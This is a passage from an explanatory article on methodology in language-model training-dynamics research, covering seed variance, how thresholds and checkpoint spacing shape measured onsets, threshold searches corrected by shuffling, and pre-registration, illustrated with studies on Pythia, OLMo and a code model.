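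Only 15 of the 278 models, about 5%, reached an accuracy of 0.30. Someone who trained ten models would have had about a 57% chance that none reached it, and might have concluded that the recipe never produces such a model. Most of this evidence comes from an artificial task, but accuracy also varied across the public Pythia seeds on a test of combining two learned facts, from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million.

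### Agreement and separation that mean little

Repeated runs are useful only if the test could have come out differently. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to be helpful, harmless or a mixture of both. They used persistent homology to track how the shape of the activations changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. This method treats the activations as a cloud of points, connects points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and loops appear or close.

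One study tested whether three objectives led to different trajectories by comparing the total separation between the trajectories with the separation after shuffling the objective labels. This test can't work with one run per objective, because shuffling only renames the three trajectories. The distances between them stay the same, so *p* is always 1, however different the trajectories are. The researchers therefore trained three seeds per objective for three of the models. Each model's nine trajectories can form three groups of three in 280 ways, so the smallest possible *p* is about 0.004.

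An early burst of change recurred across the seeds, but the three objectives were indistinguishable during it (*p* = 0.92). If each objective had been run only once, any early difference between them could easily have been seed noise. The paper also reports that instruction-tuned models change differently from base models, but this claim rests on one model, Phi-3, which was also the only model without repeated seeds.

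In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) withdrew an argument based on agreement between seeds. The study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code with GRPO, sampled 32 answers to each of 421 problems, and counted a problem as solved if a judge accepted at least one answer. Two training runs that differed only in their seed both seemed to improve slightly. Fetanat had earlier argued that the improvement was real because both runs changed in the same direction on many of the same problems.

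The agreement on direction was automatic. Each problem is either solved or unsolved, so if two runs both differ from the base model on a problem, they must agree with each other.

The overlap was also much less surprising than it seemed, because the analysis wrongly assumed that every problem was equally likely to change by chance. A model that solves a problem on half its attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 32. If it succeeds on 2% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%, so the result will often change when the same model tries again. Two runs can therefore show changes on the same borderline problems even if training did nothing. A better null would come from sampling new answers from the untrained model several times and counting how often the changes overlap.

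The gains were tiny. With a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, each run gained 0.71 percentage points, or three problems. With a smaller judge, one run gained 0.48 points (two problems) and the other 1.43 points (six problems).

### When a run cannot be repeated

Few organisations can afford to train a large model twice to check a training story. But a claim about one run can be worth making, and may not need a second run. A researcher can report that, in one run and on one test set, a score rose between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and that disabling three heads at step 2,000 removed most of the gain. If the purpose is to understand a model that people are about to use, that model is the one that matters. One run can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that a circuit never forms before a certain step.

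A single run doesn't show that models trained this way usually form the circuit at step 2,000, or that another recipe with an onset of step 3,000 is slower. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature* has the same limitation because it studies Tulu 3, a public 8-billion-parameter model with only one released checkpoint for most stages of its fine-tuning. SFT changed the graph most, followed by DPO. The final reinforcement-learning stage had two public versions, and the difference between them was at least as large as the difference between either one and the preceding DPO model. Two runs can give at best *p* ≤ 1/3, and these two also used different algorithms, so the paper presents the result only as a consistency check.

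Smaller reruns can help show which parts of a training story are likely to depend on the seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) extended an attention-head analysis to nine existing seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia at all 154 checkpoints, which required no new pretraining. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* repeated six representative configurations with three seeds each and found similar onsets across the seeds of each configuration. In *PolyPythias*, probe-score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 across model sizes. That is encouraging, but curves that all rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if their onsets differ somewhat.

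Another option is to restart only part of a model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, gave the last attention layer and the output layer of a small Qwen model new random weights 80 times, and continued training each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With one mixture, the models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. An average over the 80 models would describe neither group. If the groups were equally large, three seeds would all fall into the same group a quarter of the time. This method takes much less compute than full pretraining, but the lower layers keep what they learned before the restart, so it can't show how early training varies.

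Results from small models can also mislead researchers about large ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of differently seeded models throughout training. The predictions converged early on and then diverged sharply. Later, they slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. In *PolyPythias*, by contrast, the largest models were less stable, with two outliers among the ten largest and none among the 40 smaller ones. A rerun band estimated from the smaller models would have been far too narrow for the largest.

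## How does a threshold turn a gradual curve into an event?

The rule that sets an onset is usually a cut-off, such as a score of 0.5. Suppose a score rises over training as

*s*(*t*) = *t*² / (*t*² + 2,000²),

where *t* is the training step. This curve starts at 0, climbs fastest around step 1,150 and levels off towards 1. Nothing in particular happens at any step, but a researcher can still read an onset from it.

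| Cut-off | Onset |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | step 667 |
| 0.2 | step 1,000 |
| 0.5 | step 2,000 |
| 0.8 | step 4,000 |
| 0.9 | step 6,000 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.3 delays the onset by about 310 steps, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 delays the onset by 2,000. A small change Δ*c* in the cut-off moves the onset by about Δ*c*/*s*′(*t*), where *s*′(*t*) is the slope of the curve, so the shift is largest where the curve is flattest. Measurement error has the same effect. If the score is off by 0.03, the onset moves by about 90 steps at a cut-off of 0.2 and about 375 steps at 0.8.

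Noise also tends to make the measured onset too early, because the score can cross the threshold by chance at any checkpoint. If the true curve is flat and the threshold is two standard errors above it, 20 checkpoints with independent errors have a 37% chance of at least one false crossing. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which looks for the first layer of a network where some information becomes available, cites work showing that the first crossing is a biased estimate of onset and recommending changepoint detection instead. The study itself uses a threshold but requires the score to stay above it. In the flat example, requiring two consecutive checkpoints above the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to about 1%. The reduction is smaller if neighbouring checkpoints share test sentences.

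### Gaps between checkpoints

Suppose the researcher saved the model only at steps that are powers of two. The invented curve is 0.208 at step 1,024 and 0.512 at step 2,048. A cut-off of 0.20 puts the onset at step 1,024, and a cut-off of 0.21 puts it at step 2,048. The measured onset doubles, although the curve crosses the two cut-offs only about 30 steps apart.

The same gap can make a date look more robust than it is. Every cut-off from 0.21 to 0.51 gives step 2,048, so a researcher who tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would get the same date each time, but only because of the spacing of the checkpoints. The data support only an interval, after step 1,024 and no later than step 2,048.

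Intervals matter even more when a researcher compares two onsets. Suppose score A first passes the threshold at step 1,024 and score B at step 2,048. A's true onset is between steps 512 and 1,024, and B's is between 1,024 and 2,048. B's onset could have come almost immediately after A's or at nearly four times A's step number. If both scores first pass at the same checkpoint, either could have come first.

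Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis can also make steady growth look sudden. If a score gains one point every 1,000 steps for 100,000 steps, it has 10 points by step 10,000, which is four-fifths of the way along an axis that starts at step 1. It gains the other 90 in the last fifth.

### Pass or fail

The best-known argument about thresholds concerns model size, not training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

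Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, independently, and an answer counts only if all *L* tokens are right. Accuracy is about *p*ᴸ. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. With ten-token answers and *p* = 0.5, accuracy is about 0.1%, so on a test set as small as 100 questions the model would probably score zero and appear to lack an ability that is only weak.

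Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size when the answers were long. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

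They also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claims used one of two pass/fail metrics: whether the model's top choice was correct, or whether its output matched the target exactly. This percentage would mean less if most tasks used those metrics anyway. In a stronger test, they kept the outputs of Google's LaMDA models and changed only the metric. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the model's stated probabilities.

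Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced a jump on purpose. In a family of image-compressing networks, reconstruction error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, some cut-offs made the ability to reconstruct images seem to emerge suddenly.

The variety of the test items affects how sharp such a jump is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the pass rate as P(*Z* > τ), where *Z* is an item's underlying score and τ the cut-off. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve whose average rises steadily from 0 to 1, with τ = 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the pass rate rises from 2% to 98% as the average moves from 0.4 to 0.6. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the pass rate rises only from 16% to 84% over the whole range. A test made of near-identical template sentences could therefore show a sudden transition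 that a more varied test would not.

### Bins and the "compression phase"

Sorting continuous activations into bins applies many thresholds at once, and this was central to a long dispute about whether training has two stages. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby studied a small network that sorted 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. They estimated *I*(*X*;*T*), the mutual information between the input *X* and a layer's activations *T*, which is the number of bits of information the activations contain about the input. This estimate rose during an early "fitting" phase and then fell during a longer "compression" phase. They proposed that compression explains why deep networks perform well on new data.

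Their networks used the tanh activation function, which squeezes each neuron's output into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins. Some such step is necessary because an ordinary network adds no noise. When the inputs are continuous, the mutual information between them and the activations is generally infinite. With bins, it equals the entropy of the binned activations,

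*H*(*T*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of inputs that fall into bin *i*.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) reproduced the result and then changed the activation function to ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The researchers sorted activations into 100 bins up to the largest activation seen during training. Information about the input rose throughout training in all the ReLU layers, with no compression phase.

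They explained the difference with a single tanh neuron whose input weight grows during training:

1. When the weight is small, the outputs are close to zero and fill only the one or two middle bins, so the entropy is at most about 1 bit.
2. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins, and the entropy rises towards its limit of log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits.
3. When the weight is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1. Only the two end bins are in use, and the entropy falls back to about 1 bit.

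The neuron goes through a fitting phase and a compression phase only because its weight grows. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, and the outputs for the rest keep spreading out as the weight grows, so the entropy doesn't fall. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that did well on new data without compressing, which counts against compression as the general explanation.

Saxe and co-authors' result depended on the estimator too. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) objected that they had relied mainly on binning, and found compression with estimators that adapt to the activations. In the journal version of their paper (2019), Saxe and co-authors limited their claim about activation functions to information "computed using simple binning".

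Another approach is to study quantised networks, whose activations can take only certain values, so no one has to choose bins. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) did this and found that compression in the hidden layers still depended on the activation function. Binning therefore had not created the original tanh result, but the objection that compression isn't universal also held.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. They measured how far the information had fallen from its peak by the end of training, and in a large majority of experiments the drop was at least 25%. Networks with more of this compression did not consistently perform better on new data.

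In the examples Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, the information was highest at the first epoch (one pass through the training data), so it had no early rise. They suggest that the rise in older studies may come from the bins, because an ordinary network with small initial weights fills only a few of them.

They also showed that the estimate can fail in wide layers. With *N* test inputs it can't exceed log₂ *N* bits, and it stays near this limit when almost every input has its own pattern of activations. By their rule, 10,000 inputs are enough for a layer of about ten binary neurons. A flat information curve from a much wider layer may therefore reflect only the size of the test set.

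### Which came first?

Researchers often compare the onsets of two scores, hoping to show that one development prepared the way for another. Even with unlimited checkpoints and no noise, the order can depend on the cut-off. Suppose score A starts at 0.4 in an untrained network and rises slowly to 1, while score B starts at 0 and rises faster to 1:

*A*(*t*) = 0.4 + 0.6 *t*²/(*t*² + 4,000²)  and  *B*(*t*) = *t*²/(*t*² + 2,000²).

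With a shared cut-off of 0.5, A has its onset at step 1,789 and B at step 2,000. A crosses first because its score starts higher. If the onset is instead the step at which each score has made half of its total rise, the order reverses, with B at step 2,000 and A at step 4,000.

*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) checked a real result for this problem. The study trained 60 small transformers to multiply numbers modulo a prime, a task on which networks show grokking. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the neurons in one layer have organised around the same repeating pattern over the possible answers. Looking for such a pattern requires listing the answers in some order, so the study compared an order based on the structure of multiplication with numerical order and random orders.

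The multiplication order reached a cut-off of 0.5 first in all 60 networks. But untrained networks also scored higher in that order. For the prime 97, the 95th percentile of untrained scores was 0.24 in the multiplication order and 0.05 in numerical order, so reaching 0.5 required a rise of 0.26 in the first and 0.45 in the second. When Sivasankar required the same rise in both orders, the multiplication order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime, so the shared cut-off accounted for only part of its lead.

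The same check had mixed results on six other algebraic tasks. The order of events held in every version on four tasks, in 7 of 10 versions on a fifth, and in no version on the sixth, which is based on the symmetries of a 16-sided polygon.

A signal can consistently come before grokking without causing it. An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper treated the organisation of neurons as a causal precursor of grokking, partly because it came first, but the new version withdraws this claim. In all 179 runs that grokked, across all the tasks, the network had already memorised its training examples, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by more than the organisation of neurons did. Anything that changes while a network is memorising will therefore also come before grokking. The time when the neurons organised was only weakly related to the time when a run grokked (rank correlation 0.18).

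Intervening on the earlier development gives better evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a study of masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. Attention to grammatical relations appeared before the models improved on a grammar test, and suppressing this attention delayed the improvement. That result doesn't depend on exactly where the researchers drew the cut-offs for attention and test performance.

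A study can also test whether the order of two developments holds under other cut-offs. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) did this for simulated learners of verbs, which had to separate classes of verbs and also verbs within a class. In one of its two test cases, the learners separated verbs within a class first in all 50 seeds, under every combination of cut-offs. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), whose subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal, fixed its onset tests in advance and got no clear answer. Across six model sizes, the estimated effect of size was compatible with either earlier or later onset in larger models, and the test for change over training split three against three. By the study's definition, 66 of its 191 units developed backwards, and an onset rule that assumes a rising curve would describe those units badly.

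### Xu's study of attention circuits

Xu's study of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE involves most of these choices. Xu planned to examine ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but used only eight for OLMoE. Each model had one training run. For every attention head, Xu calculated selectivity, the attention ratio introduced earlier for induction, for six patterns, including induction, attention to the previous token and attention to the first token. A head needed a selectivity of 30 to belong to a class. To count as part of a circuit, induction and first-token heads needed 50, and previous-token heads needed 100.

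The study also uses a spectral signal from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu's companion paper. It collects a head's outputs on 2,000 sequences into a matrix with singular values σᵢ, sets *p*ᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼσⱼ², and computes

PR = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

PR is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and *k* if they are spread equally over *k* directions. A rise suggests that the head has begun to respond to differences in the text, but it does not show what the head is doing with them.

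Xu's main example is the head in Pythia that ends training among the most selective for induction. These are five of its ten checkpoints:

| Tokens (billions) | PR | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 299.9 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

PR has risen sharply by 0.5 billion training tokens, and selectivity first passes 50 at 6.3 billion, which Xu describes as a lead of about 12 times. This ratio is very uncertain because the checkpoints are far apart. PR rose between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity passed 50 between 1.07 and 6.29 billion, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 47.

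PR's lead over selectivity also depends on what counts as a rise in PR, and Xu gives no numerical rule for that. PR still rises first with a cut-off of 10 or 20, but with a cut-off of 30, PR and selectivity both cross at 6.3 billion tokens. They also tie if each has to reach half its own peak and stay there, because PR fell back to 13 after its first rise.

The date of 6 billion tokens depends partly on the choice of checkpoints. To measure noise, Xu used a different set of five Pythia checkpoints, including step 1,000, at about 2.1 billion tokens. The most selective head at that step already scored 125, so at least one head had passed 50 well before the date Xu gives for Pythia's induction circuit.

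#### The noise level

To see how high selectivity could go by chance, Xu replaced the correct target with a random position and repeated this 500 times at each of the five checkpoints.

| Pythia step | 99th percentile of noise | Maximum of noise | Highest real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7.3 | 125.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256.2 | 177.6 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74.2 | 192.4 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 767.5 | 152.0 |
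| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482.3 | 181.6 |

The 99th percentile hardly changes, so one cut-off based on it could serve for all five checkpoints. The maximum varies by a factor of about 100, because a random position is occasionally the one where a head has concentrated its attention. If Xu had required real heads to exceed the maximum, the induction circuit would have been present at step 1,000, gone by step 5,000, back by step 20,000 and gone again by step 80,000.

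A stable noise level doesn't justify a cut-off of 50, which is about 25 times higher. Between 20 and 43 of Pythia's 128 heads exceeded the 99th percentile, whereas Xu's induction circuits have three to six heads. The noise measurements also begin at step 1,000, so they don't cover the earlier steps, when the circuit was starting to form.

Numerical precision caused a separate problem at the early Pythia checkpoints. In 16-bit arithmetic, some baseline attention values were too small to represent, so the selectivity ratios became undefined. Xu used 32-bit arithmetic for Pythia instead. A program that silently counted undefined ratios as failures would have reported that no circuit existed yet, regardless of how the heads behaved.

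#### Conclusions that depend on the cut-offs

Xu also dates the spread of attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Xu concludes that induction circuits and attention sinks form at token counts that differ by a factor of 10 to 20 in OLMo and OLMoE. For this comparison, Xu dates the spread of sinks to the point where they make up half of all heads.

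| Conclusion | Result with other cut-offs |
|---|---|
| Pythia's main induction head formed between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens | Same interval for any cut-off from 4 to 171; a cut-off of 2, near the noise level, gives 0.54 to 1.07 billion |
| In OLMo, induction came well before attention sinks | Same sink date whether the cut-off is 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of heads |
| In OLMoE, induction came about 20 times earlier than sinks | About 2 times earlier if the sink cut-off is 10% of heads |
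| Early and final induction circuits share about a third of their heads | Overlap between 0.2 and 0.5 for selectivity cut-offs from 30 to 100 |

OLMo's result is robust to the choice of threshold because sinks went from 7% of its heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint. The increase was slower in OLMoE, from 69.9% of heads at 838 billion tokens to 71.5% at 1,677 billion, so Xu's 70% milestone falls at the later checkpoint. Lowering the cut-off by a tenth of a percentage point would have moved the milestone to the earlier checkpoint, at half as many tokens.

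Some heads also left the circuit through large drops in selectivity, rather than by drifting across the cut-off. OLMoE's two most selective early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. But a head with low selectivity can still contribute to induction. Disabling the second head at the end of training reduced accuracy on the induction task by 3.1 percentage points, clearly more than disabling random heads in the same layer. It had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, a step that induction also needs. Pythia's former induction heads had become attention sinks, and disabling them no longer did any damage. Under Xu's cut-off, both cases count as departures from the circuit, although only Pythia's heads had stopped helping.

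### Telling an abrupt change from a gradual one

Schaeffer and colleagues said that their results do not rule out emergent abilities, and later work has found changes that still appear with a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the correct answer all began to improve once the model's general prediction loss fell below a certain level. This is good evidence of a bend in the curve, but a score that starts to rise at a definite point can still rise gradually.

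*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation on which jumps remained under continuous metrics. It also notes that part of Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis relied on a debatable cut-off of their own. They applied it to an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, below the cut-off despite the obvious jump.

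A simultaneous jump in several continuous measures is more convincing than a jump in one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in measures that include word length and vocabulary. But measures taken from the same text can move together for one simple reason, so they aren't fully independent confirmations.

Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers, using different random seeds. They replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the runs still formed two separate groups at many model sizes. The losses also formed two groups in their experiments on a partly restarted Qwen model, where a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (*p* < 0.001). A pass/fail metric can't explain these groups, so the jump was real for individual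 models, but the share of successful runs changed gradually with model size.

For a training curve, a researcher can start by rescoring the same outputs with a continuous measure and then varying the cut-off. The time between 10% and 90% of the total rise is a useful measure of how sudden the change is. For the invented curve at the start of this section, it runs from step 667 to step 6,000, a factor of nine, so the rise is gradual. If the whole rise fits between two neighbouring checkpoints, as most of the increase in OLMo's attention sinks did, the researcher needs checkpoints from inside the gap to see whether the change is gradual and spreads over them, or is abrupt and still falls between two neighbours.

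It also helps to plot individual examples, heads and runs, because averages can mislead in both directions. Barez and colleagues note that a model may learn many separate skills abruptly while its overall loss falls smoothly, since the skills arrive at different times. Conversely, in one controlled study they describe, many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced a real, sharp jump in the model's performance.

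## What changes when the threshold is chosen after seeing the curve?

If a researcher splits unrelated data at a cut-off chosen in advance, a test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference between the two groups about one time in twenty. A researcher who tries many cut-offs and keeps the one with the largest difference will get false alarms more often. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The usual *p*-value doesn't correct for this search, because its calculation assumes a single test.

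### "Optimal" cut-points in medicine

Cancer researchers met this problem decades ago when dividing patients into high-risk and low-risk groups by a tumour marker, such as the level of a protein. There was often no natural dividing line, so many researchers tried every observed value of the marker, tested whether survival differed between patients above and below it, and published the split with the smallest *p*-value as the "optimal" cut-point.

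Altman, Lausen and colleagues criticised the practice of choosing the cut-off with the smallest *p*-value in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (1994). Altman restated the main figures in a later letter, *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (1998). The false-positive rate is around 40% instead of 5%, and a smallest *p*-value of 0.002 is roughly equivalent to an ordinary 0.05. The rate is no higher even when a search covers a hundred cut-offs, because neighbouring cut-offs put nearly all the patients in the same groups and so their tests tend to give the same result.

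Altman looked through a few recent issues of one cancer journal and found three studies that had used, or probably used, the method. One reported *p*-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two breast cancer markers. Correcting for the search over thresholds raised them to 0.29 and 0.06.

In *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher took data on 109 breast cancer patients and shuffled one marker among them so that it could no longer predict anything. They did this 100 times and searched for the best cut-off each time. The search gave a false positive (*p* < 0.05) in 44 of the 100 shuffled datasets, and a correction reduced this to 5. On the real data, the correction raised *p* from 0.007 to 0.123.

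Searching for a threshold also exaggerates the size of the effect. None of the 100 shuffled datasets gave an estimate near zero, although the true effect was zero. In simulations with no effect, the usual 95% intervals contained zero only 59.5% of the time. Claims about training would have the same problems if the researcher picked the onset that made the scores before and after it look most different.

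Researchers still choose cut-offs after seeing the data. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately to see whether it could produce a link between a gene and survival in brain cancer. Patients on one side of the best cut-off had 1.83 times the risk of death of those on the other (*p* = 0.004), but the difference was not significant after correction. When the researchers used the full range of the gene's activity and pooled three groups of patients, the estimated risk ratio was 1.11 per standard deviation, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.61.

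### Correcting for the search

The standard correction treats the whole search as one test. Hothorn and Lausen describe it in *Maximally Selected Rank Statistics in R*, a guide to their software. With shuffling, it works as follows:

1. For every cut-off μ in a range fixed beforehand, split the data and compute *S*(μ), the difference between the two groups in units of its standard error.
2. Find the largest difference, *M* = max |*S*(μ)|. This is the maximally selected statistic.
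3. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases, which removes any relation between marker and outcome.
4. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data and record its largest difference.
5. Do this *B* times, then compute the corrected *p*-value as in the random-network test, with *M* as the observed score and the shuffled maxima as the null scores.

The researcher must repeat the search for a cut-off on each shuffled dataset. If they reused the cut-off from the real data, step 4 would compare the best of many differences with a typical one, and the correction would have no effect.

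In the guide's example, the best cut-off for a gene-activity score in lymphoma patients gives *M* = 3.18. An ordinary test would give *p* ≈ 0.0015 for that value. With 9,999 shuffles, the corrected *p*-value is 0.0104, about seven times larger but still below 0.05. So a result found by searching for the best cut-off can remain significant after correction.

In large samples, a formula can replace the shuffling. If *z* is the largest standardised difference, φ is the density of the normal distribution, and the search leaves out a fraction ε of the cases at each end of the range, then

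*p* ≈ φ(*z*)(*z* − 1/*z*) log((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(*z*)/*z*.

The breast cancer data have *z* = 2.70 and ε = 0.1, which gives the corrected value of 0.123.

### Searching for a changepoint

A changepoint search does the same thing with checkpoints in place of patients and training step in place of the tumour marker. In its simplest form, an algorithm tries every position τ in a series of *T* scores and picks the one that maximises

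|average after τ − average before τ| / (σ√(1/τ + 1/(*T* − τ))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. An ordinary test of the difference at that position is invalid, as Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) explain in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, because the same data supplied both the position and the evidence.

*Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) gives an example with 100 simulated points and one real change, halfway through. The algorithm was set to find two changes, so at least one had to be spurious. The ordinary test gave a small *p*-value for both, while a test that accounted for the search gave a small *p*-value only for the real change.

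Jewell and colleagues correct the test by calculating how often a difference this large would arise with no real change nearby, counting only datasets in which the algorithm would have picked the same changepoints. Their test assumes that the series stays level between jumps and that the noise is independent from point to point.

Another option is to shuffle the order of the scores. Zeileis and Hothorn (2013), in *A toolbox of permutation tests for structural change*, found that a shuffled version of one such test could detect changes better in small samples than the usual large-sample approximation. But shuffling assumes that every order of the scores is equally likely if there is no change. Scores from a training run break this assumption because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and usually share test sentences. A score that climbs in a straight line will also produce a larger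 test statistic than nearly all its shuffled versions. The test would correctly reject a flat series, but the researcher might wrongly report a jump. A test for a jump should use null series that climb smoothly, with realistic noise, and go through the same search as the real scores.

The Ignition Index study has this problem in addition to its noisy peak. PELT placed the changepoint at step 256 because the levels on either side differed, so the 67% increase across it is probably too large even as a description of noisy data.

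### Choices that nobody counts

A researcher can list the thresholds they searched and correct for them, but other choices are harder to count. With 24 layers, three possible scores and four amounts of smoothing, there are 288 curves to choose from before anyone sets a threshold. Smoothing can also shift the apparent date of a change. If each point is averaged with the two points on each side, an abrupt jump starts to show two checkpoints early.

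*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that the problem can arise even if the researcher runs only one analysis. Suppose someone looks at the curves, sees a clear rise at layer 12, and tests only that layer. If another layer had shown the rise, they would have tested that one, so the choice of test still depended on the data. An exact correction would require knowing what the researcher would have done with every other possible dataset, which even the researcher can't say.

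*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices can matter in a finished model. Mahale searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the earlier one about Anna, Tom and the keys. The search covered 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the search method, the way of disabling components and the metric. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and each of those led to a standard statement of the circuit's location and size.

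Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in early layers (41% of combinations), and the next most common placed it mainly in late layers (28%). When both combinations used the same metric, they disagreed 59% of the time. Fixing any other single choice reduced disagreement by at most about three percentage points, and fixing the random seed, which selected the prompts, made almost no difference.

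Some of this disagreement was only about the circuit's size. When Mahale compared only the location of circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. The method therefore does better than chance, but readers of a study that reports one combination of choices can't tell how many other combinations would have pointed to different layers. A training study makes many of the same choices and adds its own, such as which checkpoints to use and what counts as an onset.

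*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends psychology's responses to similar problems as models for interpretability: larger samples, explicit corrections for multiple tests, and pre-registration. Pre-registration means writing down and dating the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. Some economists have doubted that this is worth doing when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes it more necessary, because expense used to discourage people from searching for a result. The same argument applies to checkpoint studies, since recomputing a curve from saved activations takes little compute.

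Pre-registration can also stop a researcher from weakening a claim after it fails, though a standard set in advance can still be a bad one. To prevent such weakening, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability study of small transformers, set numerical standards for its claims before the analysis.

### Wilam's study of 169 Python constructs

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, documents in unusual detail a pre-registered dating rule that went wrong. The study follows 169 Python constructs, including keywords such as `for` and built-in functions such as `len`, in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model trained largely on code. It uses 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens.

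For each construct, Wilam compared the model's activations on code that uses it with activations on text where the same token has another role, such as the word "for" in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference, or 7,373 out of 147,456, are the construct's carriers. To measure noise, Wilam generated the prompts twice with different surrounding code. The two resulting carrier sets overlapped by about 84% in trained checkpoints and 28% in an untrained model. Two random sets would overlap by 5%.

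Wilam expected the carriers of most constructs to stop changing at some point in training, and wrote nine predictions about when and in what order. The analysis plan included this rule:

1. Compare each checkpoint with a later partner that has seen between 1.25 and 2 times as many tokens.
2. Compute the kept fraction, which is the share of carriers still in the set at the partner, adjusted for noise.
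3. Call the construct settled at the first checkpoint where the kept fraction crosses 0.70 and then stays above it to the end.

The plan also called for repeating the analysis at every cut-off from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, so that the conclusion would not depend on the choice of 0.70. Before analysing the model's checkpoints, Wilam recorded a cryptographic hash of the plan, a code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text.

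#### Twelve dates, then 169

The rule dated twelve constructs, all to the checkpoint at 1.527 trillion tokens. The noise at that checkpoint was normal, and the dates resulted from the choice of partners.

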